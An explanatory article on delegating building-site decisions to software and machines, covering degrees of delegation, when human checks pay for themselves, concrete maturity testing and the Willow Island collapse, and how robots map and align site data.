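# Delegating operational decisions to automated systems on building sites

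## How a building site runs and what handing over a decision means

A building site is a temporary workplace where several firms turn a design into a structure. The work requires constant small decisions: which area to dig next, where to tip the spoil, which crew gets the crane, whether to turn away a late load of concrete. Site staff make most of them by looking around and talking to each other. Some contractors now pass part of this work to software that combines sensor readings, digital designs, schedules and delivery data, and either recommends what to do or operates machines directly.

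An operational decision is a choice made during the work about what happens next, where and when it happens, which machine or crew does it, or which material they use. For example, a crew makes an operational decision when it chooses which column to pour this morning, but the column's position is a design decision. Some operational decisions can also affect the design. If a foreman accepts a substitute grade of gravel because the right one is late, that may alter the design, and someone with authority over the design ought to know.

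### Who decides what

Britain's Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 set out the main roles on a building project. The client, for whom the project is carried out, must appoint the others and allow enough time and resources, according to *Managing health and safety in construction*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator. Designers prepare and change the design, and must remove or reduce foreseeable risks in the process. The main contractor (the "principal contractor" in the regulations) plans, manages and coordinates the construction phase whenever more than one contractor is involved. Subcontractors run their own part of the job, such as steelwork or drainage, but HSE requires them to follow the main contractor's directions. All of these are duty holders, meaning people or firms with a specific legal safety obligation,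 and one firm may fill several of the roles.

The site manager has no separate place in that scheme, but normally works for the main contractor and makes or settles many of the day's operational decisions. *Enhancing Decision Support in Construction through Industrial AI* (Khanna, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) describes site managers as facing dynamic, unpredictable situations that need timely decisions about material handling, equipment, resources and safety. Machine operators count as workers in the regulations, and so do foremen, as HSE's *What do I need to do?* makes clear. Yet operators make many decisions themselves, such as how deep to cut, whether the ground will bear the machine, and whether to stop because somebody has walked behind it. Hardly anyone writes these decisions down. A contractor who takes the operator out of the cab has to identify all of them and assign each one to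 software or another person.

### Where the next truckload goes

A truck of fill arrives at a half-built road embankment. The design model, a three-dimensional digital description of the finished structure (often called BIM, for building information model), gives the height and shape of each stretch. The schedule shows which stretch the roller needs by the afternoon. The foreman knows from the delivery data that five more trucks are ten minutes behind. He also knows from walking round the site that last night's rain has softened the nearest ramp and that two surveyors are standing in the bay beyond it. The plan puts the truck in that bay, but the foreman sends it to the far end, accepts the longer haul, and radios the drivers behind.

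This job, assigning tasks, routes and loading points to machines while work is under way, is called dispatch. Software can do it only if the information from all four sources reaches it in a usable form, as part of a site model. A site model is the system's stored picture of the design, terrain, routes, machines, people, materials and progress. The soft ramp is the difficult one to include, because nobody planned it and no document records it.

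On two Japanese jobs, the contractor supplied part of that picture automatically. *「i-Construction 2.0」の２年目（2025 年度）の取組成果をまとめました* (2026), the infrastructure ministry's account of the second year of a national programme to automate construction, describes both. On one, a road-paving job, a coordinator used to make about ten telephone calls a day to match the asphalt trucks to the paving machine. After the contractor put the trucks' positions on a phone app, the calls stopped and one person could manage the supply of material instead of two. The asphalt plant also used the positions to judge when to start and stop its machinery.

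The other job was a river excavation. The contractor set the number of trucks using records from the digging machines, which showed how much soil each day's work had produced and how much lay in the stockpile. Then a flood carried away about 2,760 cubic metres of the stockpile. The contractor measured the loss by comparing a drone survey with the machines' records, which took about two days, including paperwork, instead of the usual five. It then added three trucks for nine days to avoid falling behind.

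### Four degrees of delegation

On the river job, the system supplied figures as advice. A person who distrusted them could have ignored them and ordered no extra trucks.

A system that acts after approval goes further by preparing the whole decision, which takes effect only when a person accepts it. *Robotics Under Construction* (Uchiito, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the machine maker Komatsu and the construction technology firm EARTHBRAIN, predicts that site planning will pass through this stage. Software would plan how to move materials and use equipment, and experienced managers would review the plan before machines carried it out. The protection this gives depends on the review. A manager who approves forty plans a day without opening them has in effect moved to a higher degree of delegation, even if the procedure still requires approval.

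The same engineers' own transport system is a good example of action under supervision. It drives a tracked carrier, a dump truck on crawler tracks with a top speed of 10 km/h. A person chooses the vehicles and marks the zones in which they may travel. Fleet software then calculates a route and sends the carrier a list of movements, which it carries out without further approval. A supervisor, the person who watches one or more automated systems and can intervene, follows progress on a screen or phone and can pause the work. Most people on the site also carry a remote stop button.

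The same system can pause a carrier without human approval. People and machines on the site carry satellite positioning devices, and if one of them enters a zone reserved for the carrier, the software issues a pause command at once. It also stops the vehicle if a connected device stops transmitting. Waiting for a person's approval would delay the stop when seconds matter. The developers left sensor-based obstacle detection out of the first version, so a visitor without a positioning device would not trigger the pause.

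An unchecked decision, in the strict sense, is one that takes effect before a person has reviewed it. The carrier's route meets that definition too, because nobody reviews it before the carrier sets off. A supervisor can interrupt the carrier, but only if they are paying attention and have enough time to act. The degree of delegation has to be described for each decision rather than for the machine as a whole, because people choose this carrier's task, software picks its route under supervision, and the carrier pauses without anyone's involvement.

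Engineers more often grade the technology as a whole. In *Proposal of a Benchmark Indicator for Automated Construction Technology*, a 2025 robotics conference paper, Yamauchi, Abe and colleagues use a scale for earthworks from level 0 (manual work) to level 5 (full autonomy under any conditions). At level 2.9 a single machine performs its essential tasks alone. At level 3 several machines work together, but people still plan the job for that particular site. At level 4 the system does the planning. They put automated tunnelling and dam building, including the Japanese contractor Kajima's system, at level 3 because these still relied heavily on expert planners, and they found no examples above that level. So as of 2025 even the most advanced sites had handed over only the execution of a plan. People still did the planning, which the Japanese trade calls *dandori*.

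### Three kinds of system

People use the word "agent" for very different products, which a buyer can easily confuse. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents in Construction* (Samsami, June 2026), a review by a civil engineer at the University of New Haven, sorts them into three kinds. Perceptual systems monitor the site through cameras, drones or other sensors and report what they detect, such as a worker without a hard hat. Cognitive systems reason over documents and data. Most are language-model agents, which are software built on a large language model that reads information, chooses steps and acts through other programs. Embodied systems are machines that move, such as survey drones, bricklaying robots and driverless excavators like those of the American firm Bedrock Robotics.

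Samsami then rates each kind in five areas of work. "Mature" means several peer-reviewed studies or commercial deployments, "emerging" means early studies or pilots, and "sparse" means little or no published work.

| Kind of system | Safety monitoring | Design and modelling | Project and contract management | Progress monitoring | On-site automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Mature | Emerging | Sparse | Mature | Emerging |
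| Cognitive | Emerging | Emerging | Emerging | Emerging | Sparse |
| Embodied | Emerging | Sparse | Sparse | Mature (aerial survey) | Emerging |

The ratings are one reviewer's judgement. Samsami calls them qualitative and did not derive them from a count of papers. They also measure how much evidence exists, not how often a system errs. Hard-hat detection is rated "mature" partly because of a 2020 study with precision and recall near 96 percent on test images, but the review notes that detectors do worse with distant objects and in poor light, both common on building sites. A detector can report that a worker is near an excavator, but someone else must decide whether that is dangerous.

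Some of the evidence is also old for a fast-moving field. The view that robots cannot yet build without human oversight is based largely on a 2020 robotics survey. The warning that language models are too imprecise for safety-critical calculation comes mainly from a 2025 review, which predates the current models. Samsami expects the cognitive row in particular to change quickly.

### Why sites are harder than factories

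Work on a building site changes the site itself, whereas a factory engineer can fix the layout, fence off the robots and keep the floor level. Uchiito and colleagues found that maps of the whole site sometimes need updating every hour; a passing heavy vehicle can deform the ground so much that the old map is no longer accurate. Their trial maps showed traffic cones, and even a whirlwind of dust, as fixed features. A heap of soil that blocks the way in the morning may be gone, or drivable, by the afternoon.

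The same vehicle needs different control on clay and on rock, and rain changes how well its tracks or wheels grip. The settings that keep a carrier on its path depend on its load, the soil and possibly the temperature of the hydraulic fluid. Sensors mounted low collect mud, those mounted high leave blind spots beside the machine, and an excavator's arm obstructs those at middle height. A contractor therefore has to state operating limits, the conditions of ground, weather, people nearby and communications within which a system may act unchecked, and these limits may need to change with the seasons.

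A manufacturer usually owns its production data, and one year's records help with the next. Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026) point out in *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* that construction data come from many firms working to varying standards and start afresh with each project. A subcontractor may move its scaffold without updating anyone else's model.

Mistakes on a building site are also expensive to undo. If a crew lays a drain at the wrong level and another crew pours a floor over it, the floor has to come up too. The trade calls removing or correcting faulty work "rework", and firms will pay a good deal to guard against it. Japanese dredging contractors, for instance, kept crews and vessels waiting for the analysis of the seabed survey, which could take about a week, in case it showed that they had dug too little. The ministry now has software that removes most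 of the false readings and can cut the analysis to about an hour. A person must still look through every survey point at the end, including the ones the software deleted.

### How far adoption has gone

The most widely quoted figures come from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a professional body based in London. Sawhney and Pitman's *Artificial intelligence in construction report* summarises responses from more than 2,200 professionals in the first quarter of 2025. About 45 percent reported no AI use in their organisation, and 34 percent reported early pilots. Just under 12 percent reported regular use in specific processes, 1.5 percent reported regular use across several processes, and fewer than 1 percent said AI was embedded throughout their organisation.

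A year later, in the first quarter of 2026, Storey and colleagues found from 1,883 construction responses that the group with no AI use had shrunk by more than a third. Pilots accounted for 39 percent and regular use for 19 percent. Only about 4 percent reported widespread or full integration, and full integration alone was still under 1 percent. The two years are not quite comparable, because 48 percent of the 2025 respondents were British, while the 2026 figures weight each world region equally, and Britain is the most cautious region. But regular use almost doubled within Britain as well, so the change in weighting cannot explain the whole shift.

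Other surveys give higher numbers. *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs* (Loria, 2026) reports that 15 percent of North American respondents to a poll by the consultancy Berkeley Research Group had fully integrated AI. *Construction AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Cybersecurity Controls*, in Contractor magazine, reports that all 125 American construction executives surveyed by the law firm Jones Walker were using, piloting or exploring AI, though only 47 percent had a written policy on its use. The surveys differ in their samples and in what they mean by "use", which can range from a chatbot that drafts letters to a fleet of driverless trucks.

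Professionals surveyed by PlanRadar, a company that sells construction software, were less confident in AI making decisions than in AI preparing work or advising. The survey asked 2,330 people to rate their confidence in AI across 18 everyday tasks, on a scale from −100 to +100. The average was +43 where AI prepares the work or advises and +20 where it makes the decision itself, according to Khaleej Times' *AI in construction* (2026). Only one in five had built AI into their work through automated workflows or agents.

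Japan counts actual jobs, which is a firmer measure, although the count covers only works that the national ministry commissions. In fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026, the ministry recorded nine works with automated machines, up from four the year before. Works with remotely controlled machines rose from 21 to 41. In a far larger group, which grew from 45 to 111, site data helped people adjust crews, trucks and schedules, as in the paving and river jobs. The automated works had been confined to dams and erosion control, but in fiscal 2025 they also included river, road and coastal jobs. On one beach project at Komatsu, on the Sea of Japan coast, a regional contractor used both methods. An operator remotely controlled the excavator that loaded the sand, and a crawler carrier hauled and tipped it automatically.

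## Choosing which decisions need no human check

A contractor that hands decisions to software has to choose which ones a person should review before they take effect. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, treats this as a design choice that depends on the decision, and the same approach suits a building site. The cost of a mistake and the cost of a review vary widely between decisions, and a contractor can roughly estimate both before the system goes live.

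### Listing and rating the decisions

The people who do the work now are the best source for the list of decisions. Somebody follows one truck or one concrete pour through a shift and writes down every choice, including those that go unnoticed because the answer is usually "carry on". Some entries combine two decisions and need splitting. For example, "Send the next truck to bay 4" covers a route, which the dispatcher can change by radio, and a material, which the roller may bury within the hour.

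The contractor then rates each decision by the loss if it is wrong, whether the crew can undo it, how long an error takes to show, what a check would cost, and what the check would catch. The loss should include delay, rework and injury, no matter who bears them. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Decision | Loss if wrong | Can the crew undo it? | When an error shows | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
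| Send a truck to a tipping area | A wasted trip | Yes, by redirecting the truck | Within minutes | A look at the screen: quick, catches most errors |
| Choose fill for an embankment layer | Digging out later layers | Only until the next layer covers it | Weeks or months | Soil test: slower, fairly reliable |
| Accept a late load of concrete | A weak column or slab | Only before the pour | Days or weeks | Test of the wet concrete: minutes, misses some faults |
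| Remove supports from fresh concrete | Collapse | No | At once, or when the next load arrives | Strength test in the structure: hours, reliable |

How long an error takes to show matters because other work is built on top of it in the meantime. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the cost of verifying a task as the expert's wage multiplied by the time until the outcome is known, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns in milliseconds that code will not compile, but an embankment may take a winter to settle. An engineer who has seen many embankments can predict problems before they appear, but also charges more.

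### When a check pays

Suppose the system gets a decision wrong with probability p, and a wrong decision costs L. Without a check, the average loss is p × L. A check costs c, which includes the reviewer's wages and the cost of everything that stands idle meanwhile, and it catches a share q of the errors. The average cost with the check is therefore c + p × (1 − q) × L. Comparing the two, the check pays when

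c < p × q × L.

Strictly, L is the net loss avoided, because somebody still has to correct an error after catching it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, make that deduction explicit by valuing a check at the chance that the AI errs, times the chance that the worker notices, times the net gain from redoing the task, minus the cost of checking. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition from the error rate that remains after review. Its advantage is that it also covers reviewers who introduce mistakes of their own. If a tired dispatcher overrules as many good assignments as bad ones, the check is worthless, however little it costs.

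In this invented example, software sends trucks to the wrong tipping area 2 percent of the time. A dispatcher would catch 80 percent of those errors, and each uncaught error wastes $150 of haulage. Checking an assignment therefore saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $150 = $2.40. A two-minute check costs $7, at $60 an hour for the dispatcher and $150 an hour for the waiting truck and driver, so the contractor should let the truck go without one. The check would be worth its cost only if the software erred at least about 6 percent of the time.

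The $7 figure also applies only if the dispatcher is available immediately. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds a congestion cost to reviewers' time, because each minute they spend on one item delays everything behind it. On a busy site, this can exceed the cost of the check. In a standard queueing model, with trucks arriving at random and checks varying in length, each truck waits about eight minutes for its two-minute check if the dispatcher is busy 80 percent of the time. That wait adds $20 per truck.

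The result reverses if the error concerns the material. If digging out a layer of unsuitable fill costs $10,000, and the error and detection rates stay the same, the check is worth $160.

### Removing the supports from fresh concrete

Fresh concrete is held by formwork, the mould that shapes it, and often by props, until it can carry its own weight and whatever load the crew puts on it. Suppose a system releases these supports too early once in 1,000 times, a proper strength test would catch 90 percent of those mistakes, and a collapse costs $20 million. Each test is then worth 0.001 × 0.9 × $20 million = $18,000 on average. That is 36 times the cost of a $500 test, and the test would still be worth doing if it also delayed the crew for a day at a cost of $10,000.

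The usual way to automate this decision is the maturity method. Concrete hardens through a reaction between cement and water that runs faster when warm, so age alone is a poor guide to strength. The method combines age and temperature in one number and assumes that two samples of the same mix with the same number are equally strong. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Estimating Concrete Strength by the Maturity Method* (2019), which engineers know as C1074, gives the simpler formula:

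M = sum of (T − T0) × time.

T is the average temperature of the concrete during each interval, and T0, the datum temperature, is the temperature below which the concrete is assumed to gain no strength. *Maturity Methods to Estimate Concrete Strength* (2021), a guide from the NRMCA, the American trade association for concrete suppliers, suggests a datum of 0 °C for a common Portland cement at between 0 and 40 °C. With that datum, 48 hours at 15 °C give 15 × 48 = 720 °C-hours, and 48 hours at 5 °C give 240.

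To turn that number into a strength, a laboratory first makes at least 15 cylinders of the mix and puts temperature sensors in at least two of them. It normally crushes a pair after 1, 3, 7, 14 and 28 days, and plots strength against maturity. Suppose the mix reaches the engineer's required strength at 600 °C-hours. At a steady 15 °C the supports can come out after 40 hours, but at 5 °C they must stay for 120 hours, or five days. Software can repeat this calculation every half-hour for every sensor and book the crew as soon as the total passes 600.

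A sensor in a warm spot would cause the system to release the supports too early. If the sensor reads 15 °C while an exposed edge of the slab is at 5 °C, the system releases the supports after 40 hours, when the edge has reached 200 °C-hours, a third of what it needs. ASTM therefore requires sensors at the places that matter most for exposure and structural load, and gives exposed parts of slabs and the joints between slabs and columns as typical examples.

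Temperature sensors cannot detect a change in the mix. If the supplier switches to a slower cement, or a load arrives with too much water, the maturity total climbs as before, but the laboratory's curve no longer matches the concrete delivered.

An instrument's settings can also produce a misleading figure. Some commercial instruments have a fixed datum temperature. If one uses −10 °C and the laboratory used 0 °C, the instrument will show 720 °C-hours for the slab that spent two days at 5 °C, the same figure as for the warm slab. C1074 also allows a second formula, in which the reaction speeds up exponentially with temperature. With the constant that NRMCA suggests for ordinary cement, two days at 15 °C count for about 1.9 times as much as two days at 5 °C, instead of three times as much under the simple sum. NRMCA considers the second formula a better description of how concrete behaves,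 but American highway agencies more often use the simple sum, which is more cautious in cold weather.

Contractors are also under pressure to reuse formwork, because they have a limited supply and cannot start the next pour until the crew has stripped it from the last one. A planner under that pressure may average the sensor readings instead of using the coldest, or discard a low reading as a fault. Software that minimises idle formwork can do the same, unless the required strength is a fixed limit that it cannot trade against time.

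An engineer who approves the release after glancing at the maturity total will miss nearly all of these errors. For that check, q might be 0.02 instead of 0.9, which would make the check worth $400, less than it costs. A useful check measures strength another way, such as by pulling an embedded insert out of the concrete or crushing a cylinder cast inside the slab. C1074 requires a supplementary test of the concrete before crews remove formwork based on a maturity estimate.

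### The Willow Island collapse

On 27 April 1978, the top ring of a half-built cooling tower at Willow Island, West Virginia, collapsed and took the scaffold with it, killing all 51 workers on it. The tower was then 166 feet (51 m) high. Its scaffold, formwork and hoists hung from the concrete shell and climbed as the shell grew, normally by one five-foot ring, or "lift", a day. Each morning carpenters loosened the formwork from the previous day's lift, the crew jacked the assembly upwards, and by about ten o'clock the next concrete was arriving. The routine that workers described to investigators included no test of the concrete's strength before the jacking.

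The National Bureau of Standards carried out the official investigation for the federal workplace safety agency. In *Investigation of Construction Failure of Reinforced Concrete Cooling Tower at Willow Island*, Lew, Fattal and colleagues (1979) first ruled out the hoisting and scaffolding parts as the origin of the collapse. They estimated that the concrete in lift 28, where the collapse began, was about 20 hours old and had a strength of about 220 psi (1.5 MPa). They concluded that the most probable cause was loading the shell before this concrete was strong enough.

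Two of the errors described above also appeared in the investigators' own evidence. The test cylinders for lift 28 spent their first day at the foot of the tower, in different temperatures from the concrete at the top, and Lew and colleagues thought the lift's real strength might have been nearer 200 psi. They obtained cement from the tower's supplier six weeks after the collapse to recreate the concrete. At three days, this cement was 27 percent stronger than a sample that safety inspectors had collected from the same supplier on 2 May. The recreated concrete gained strength along a different curve, so the investigators used other tests to estimate the strength of lift 28.

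Lew and Fattal (1980) found in *Analysis of Construction Conditions Affecting the Structural Response of the Cooling Tower* that lift 28 would have begun to fail at any strength up to 1,000 psi, and that a safety factor of two required 4,000 psi, about 18 times its actual strength. They also found that the required strength depended on the hoists. Ten days before the collapse, the crew had moved the ground anchor of a cable that guided the concrete buckets. Lift 28 would probably have held if the anchor had stayed where it was. A system that compared maturity with a fixed threshold would have missed this change because it affected the load, not the concrete.

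The tower's earlier progress was also poor evidence that the work was safe. Halvorsen and Farahmandnia (1985), in *The Willow Island Collapse*, compared the autumn and spring phases of construction. The weather was similar, but the crew worked faster in spring and so loaded the concrete when it was less mature. More than half of the spring lifts rested on concrete about as immature as lift 28. They suggest the tower might have fallen sooner if several days of rain had not apparently slowed the work. Anyone who had estimated p from the number of mornings without an accident would have put it far too low.

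### How delegation changes the checker

The rule assumes q is fixed, but people look less carefully when they expect the software to be right. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an employer who can give the final say to a worker or to an AI. The AI finds the employer's best option with probability E, while the worker can find a good option only by making an effort. If the AI has the final say, the worker's effort matters only when the AI finds nothing, so the worker tries less hard, and less still as the AI improves. They compare this to a driver falling asleep at the wheel.

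In the simplest version of the model, the AI has the final say and finds the answer with probability E, while a worker who shares the employer's goals succeeds with probability 1 − E. The employer then gets E + (1 − E)² of the best possible result. That is 100 percent with no AI or a perfect one, but 75 percent with an AI that finds the answer half the time. The example is extreme because it assumes that a motivated worker without an AI always succeeds, but it shows how a mediocre system can leave a firm worse off than having none.

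Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer who needs an alert worker may do better to leave the authority with that worker, or to choose a less reliable AI on purpose. One of their four types of AI, "antagonistic" AI, makes proposals that workers dislike so much that they work harder to avoid them. Contractors should not use this type near a crane. Reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, so a contractor should not assume that a reviewer who caught 90 percent of errors in a trial will still do so after a year with almost none.

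In Huang and colleagues' model, a small difference in how well workers detect errors can move them from careful checking to none, even if they are neither biased nor lazy. Two foremen of nearly equal skill could therefore treat the same software in opposite ways. Each would be acting sensibly in their own interest, but the firm, which bears more of the loss, might want both to check.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, assumes that an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to fix and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. Under these assumptions, checking takes more time than it saves when the error rate is below about 0.85 percent. Above that rate, a well-informed worker spends less time checking as the AI improves, so the work gets faster, but errors keep escaping at about 0.85 percent.

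The same model gives a reason to trust the AI too little rather than too much. Counting the errors they miss, workers who think the AI errs ten times less often than it does can lose 33.5 minutes per task, while those who think it errs ten times more often lose only 7. Lijo also tested this on an AI reviewer that checked business briefs. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. The experiment involved no people, but it is relevant to contractors who plan to have one AI check another.

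### Where the rule fails

A contractor seldom knows the error rate p, and cannot know it for a new system. The contractor can still calculate how low p would have to be for the check to cost more than it saves, which is c ÷ (q × L). This threshold is about 6 percent for the truck and about 1 in 36,000 for the concrete. By a standard statistical rule of thumb that Lijo applies to AI, showing with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below a given level takes about 3 divided by that level in consecutive checked decisions, all of them correct. That means about 50 truck assignments, or more if the contractor wants to allow for a few errors, and about 108,000 removals of concrete supports, far more than any single project involves. Measuring p still requires testing, but the contractor can use this calculation to see for which decisions that is realistic.

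The rule also treats each decision separately, but a single fault, such as a wrong map, can make many decisions wrong at once. This is called a common-cause error. Suppose a site makes 200 truck assignments a day and 2 percent are wrong. If the errors are independent, about four trucks a day go to the wrong place, at a cost of $600. Now suppose the software is normally perfect but on one day in 50 has the wrong map and misdirects all 200 trucks. The average loss is the same, but the site loses $30,000 in one day, and probably more, because 200 misplaced loads block the site in a way that four do not. The site can address this by applying the rule to the map. A morning check that catches 80 percent of bad maps is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $30,000 = $480 a day, while checking each truck still costs more than it saves.

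A second AI reviewer may do little to prevent such errors. If it relies on the same wrong map as the first system, it will approve every truck. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems that check each other can share blind spots and so create false confidence.

The hardest problem is that L depends on whose losses are counted. If a failure causes $20 million in losses, a subcontractor with $400,000 in assets can lose only $400,000. The concrete check is therefore worth 0.001 × 0.9 × $400,000 = $360 to the subcontractor, less than the $500 it costs, so skipping it looks sensible. The client, the insurers and the people under the slab bear the rest of the loss. Catalini and colleagues describe the same pattern across the economy, where firms can gain from using unverified AI while others carry much of the risk. A main contractor can correct for this by including everyone's losses in L and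 requiring the check in the subcontract.

Even if L includes every loss, it puts a price on lives, and the workers on the Willow Island scaffold had no part in setting the pace of work that endangered them. For decisions that can kill, it seems wiser to require a check from the start and use the calculation only to choose the best check.

### Checking a sample

A contractor can check a random sample of decisions instead of all or none. If the dispatcher reviews one truck assignment in 20, the average cost of checking falls from $7 to 35 cents per truck, and the results give a running estimate of p. Sampling can also reveal a bad map that the morning check missed, though slowly. If the map sends half the trucks to the wrong place and the dispatcher spots 80 percent of the errors in the sample, the dispatcher catches the first error after about 50 trucks on average. By then about 25 have gone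 to the wrong place, at a cost of $3,750. Reviewing the first few trucks after every change of map or haul route would usually find the fault sooner.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) offers a more systematic method. The AI attaches a confidence score to each decision. A person reviews every decision below a threshold and a small random share of those above it. Each time a review finds an error, the method adjusts the threshold. It gives extra weight to errors from the random share because each represents many errors that nobody reviewed. In the long run, the share of errors that escape review settles close to a target the user has chosen. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but people then have to review more decisions. The method assumes that reviewers correct every error they see, and Gibbs and colleagues tested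 it on text and data labelling, not on machines.

The guarantee weakens when errors are rare. With 5 percent random checks and a moderate step size of 0.1, which sets how fast the threshold moves, Gibbs and colleagues' formula keeps the share of escaped errors within 1.5 percentage points of the target after 2,000 errors, but only within 15 points after 200. A contractor who removes supports 1,000 times, with one error expected, gets no guarantee. Random checks would be unsuitable there anyway, because they could skip the one bad slab and fail to prevent its collapse.

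Checking a random share of decisions is worthwhile even when the software is good at flagging its own doubtful cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in the American food-assistance programme. When the AI detected fewer of the errors, reviewing only the cases it flagged brought 17 jurisdictions to their accuracy target. Adding ordinary review of the unflagged cases raised that number to 25. However, the combined approach was more vulnerable to reviewers who failed to correct a flagged error, because flagged cases got no second look. The same problem would arise on a site if a dispatcher cleared a warning about a truck without fixing the assignment, and the truck then dropped out of the sample.

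## Giving the system an accurate picture of the site

An error at any step between the sensor and the dispatch software can produce a wrong map, like the one that misdirected 200 trucks in the earlier example. Software has to work out where each sensor was, fit its measurements to the design model, identify the objects in them and write the result into the site model. An error at one step carries over to the next, often with no record of how large it might be.

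### Locating each machine

Most machines on open ground find their position by satellite. An ordinary receiver can be off by several metres, so construction machines add corrections from a fixed receiver at a surveyed point nearby, which can reduce the error to a few centimetres. Komatsu's crawler carrier combines these readings with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Even with these sensors, Uchiito and colleagues could not directly measure the angle between the carrier's rotating upper body and its tracks, or in some cases the weight of its load.

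A machine can lose the satellite signal indoors, beside tall structures or while driving beneath a loading hopper. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can track its position instead. Software compares each scan with earlier ones to calculate how far the machine has moved, but small errors add up and the estimated position drifts. Estimates from cameras drift too. *BIM-Informed Visual SLAM for Construction Environments* (2025) matched walls recorded by a depth camera with walls in the design model, which cut the error in a robot's estimated path by an average of 25 percent on several real sites.

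Machines also report their own speed, load and bucket movements. This telemetry supplied the daily digging figures on the Japanese river job.

### Aligning measurements with the design model

A lidar scan is a cloud of points measured from the scanner's position. To compare it with the design model, software has to move the cloud until the two line up. The standard method, iterative closest point (ICP), pairs each measured point with the nearest point in the model and calculates the shift and rotation that minimize the total squared distance between pairs. It repeats this with new pairs until the alignment barely changes. ICP needs a good starting position, because otherwise it can settle on a poor fit that any small movement would make worse. For example, a scan of a row of identical columns may fit almost as well when shifted by one bay.

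In *Automated construction progress monitoring coupling lidar inertial odometry and building information modeling*, Stührenberg, Tandon and Smarsly (2025) obtain the starting position from printed tags placed at the same locations in the building and the model. Their software then accepts a match only if more than 65 percent of the lidar points lie within 60 cm of the model and the typical error of those points is below 10 cm. In four recordings from a real site, the estimated position was typically off by 10 to 16 cm, and at worst by just over a metre.

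Loose objects are harder to align than walls, because the software can tip them over to get a closer fit. Akhavian, Amani and colleagues (2025), in *Building Information Models to Robot-Ready Site Digital Twins (BIM2RDT)*, address this with a penalty for tilting. A four-legged robot walks the site with a depth camera, and an object detector searches the images for items named in the design model, such as cones, barrels and crates. The software then places each object by minimising

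½ × sum of (weight × squared distance) + γ × (1 − cos θ),

where θ is the object's tilt from upright and γ sets how much tilt matters. The penalty is zero for an upright object and 2γ for one that is upside down. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, sets the strength of the penalty from the object's name, on the reasoning that a heavy crate is less likely to have tipped over than a traffic cone. The published prompt seems to work against this, however, because it asks for a smaller value when an object is unlikely to be tilted.

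Akhavian and colleagues compared the method with ordinary ICP in four scenarios. In the first three, which showed one arrangement from different viewpoints, it reduced the typical error by 88, 10 and 64 percent. In the fourth, which included scaffolding, a tripod and pallets, its typical error was 2 percent higher than ordinary ICP's and its largest error 31 percent higher, even though ordinary ICP had placed the tripod upside down. Distance error alone is therefore a poor measure of correct placement. The summary range of 64 to 88 percent leaves out half the scenarios. The paper gives no units for the distances, so readers cannot tell whether the fit would be good enough for a particular job.

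BIM2RDT also adds readings from wearable vibration sensors to the site model. When a worker's eight-hour average exposure reaches 2.5 m/s², the system creates a task for a safety instructor to intervene. Akhavian and colleagues ran all their tests in controlled settings. They say the system depends on a good design model and does not yet fully resolve conflicts between data sources. They advise contractors to treat its output as an aid to coordination, not as the contractual record of what has been built.

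A scan can fit the shape of a room in the design model perfectly and still be misleading. In *When to Trust the BIM*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a robot scanning a single room from inside. The room appears to be 20 cm from its position in the design model, either because the builders put it in the wrong place or because the robot's estimate of its own position is wrong. The scan is the same in both cases, so scanning the room again can't show which explanation is correct. The robot can find out by scanning a wall outside the door whose position is known independently. Software that always treats the design model as correct would shift the robot's estimated position by 20 cm, hiding the error if the builders had misplaced the room.

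The method names a cause only when the evidence rules out the others, and it leaves a person to check any changes to the design model. In 7,200 simulated cases with too little evidence, it named a cause 120 times and was wrong once. A comparison method limited to the same number of answers was wrong 38 times. In 5,600 cases with enough evidence, the new method gave 5,574 answers, all correct.

Because of this caution, the method sometimes gives no position for the robot. On one floor of a university building, it gave none in 37 of 148 outputs in one session and 19 of 106 in another. It also missed some errors, including a heading that was about 8 degrees out. When Zhang and colleagues shifted a corridor in the model by 10 cm, the robot's estimated position moved by almost exactly as much, so the scan and the model still appeared to agree. The method marked the direction of the shift as unverified,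 but a progress check that ignored the mark would have wrongly reported that the corridor matched the model.

### Recognising people, obstacles and rooms

Software also has to identify what it has measured. Uchiito and colleagues' camera system reported obstacles that were not there, partly because "obstacle" covers so many kinds of object. The better of two methods for finding drivable ground was too slow for the vehicle's computer. Early versions of the camera system in *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026) confidently reported safety violations that the images did not support. Its developers also had trouble matching protective equipment to individual workers in a group.

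Rooms under construction are hard to recognise because they lack the furniture that distinguishes a kitchen from an office. *CORNAV* (Ali Pour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested software that divides a robot's map into rooms and labels them from images. The software found 30 areas where the floor plans showed 54 rooms, and labelled only one correctly. On one construction floor, it found two areas instead of 18 rooms.

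CORNAV takes the rooms from ordinary floor plans, so it does not need a full BIM. It aligns the plan with the robot's map and converts the work schedule into zones that open and close at set times. The robot may not enter a "hard" zone, such as one with wet concrete. It may cross a "soft" zone, but the route planner counts each step there as five. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, reads the schedule's hazard notes for each soft zone and scores them against four safety rules. A score of 0.7 or more turns the zone into a hard one.

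Ali Pour and colleagues tested the system on an office floor and three floors of an active construction site, using data that a four-legged robot had recorded earlier. It succeeded in 72.2 percent of 54 requests with the floor plans and 13.0 percent without them. Success depended on identifying the right target, and the success rate did not change when the schedules or the safety check were switched off. The system returned a usable path for only 46.3 percent of the requests.

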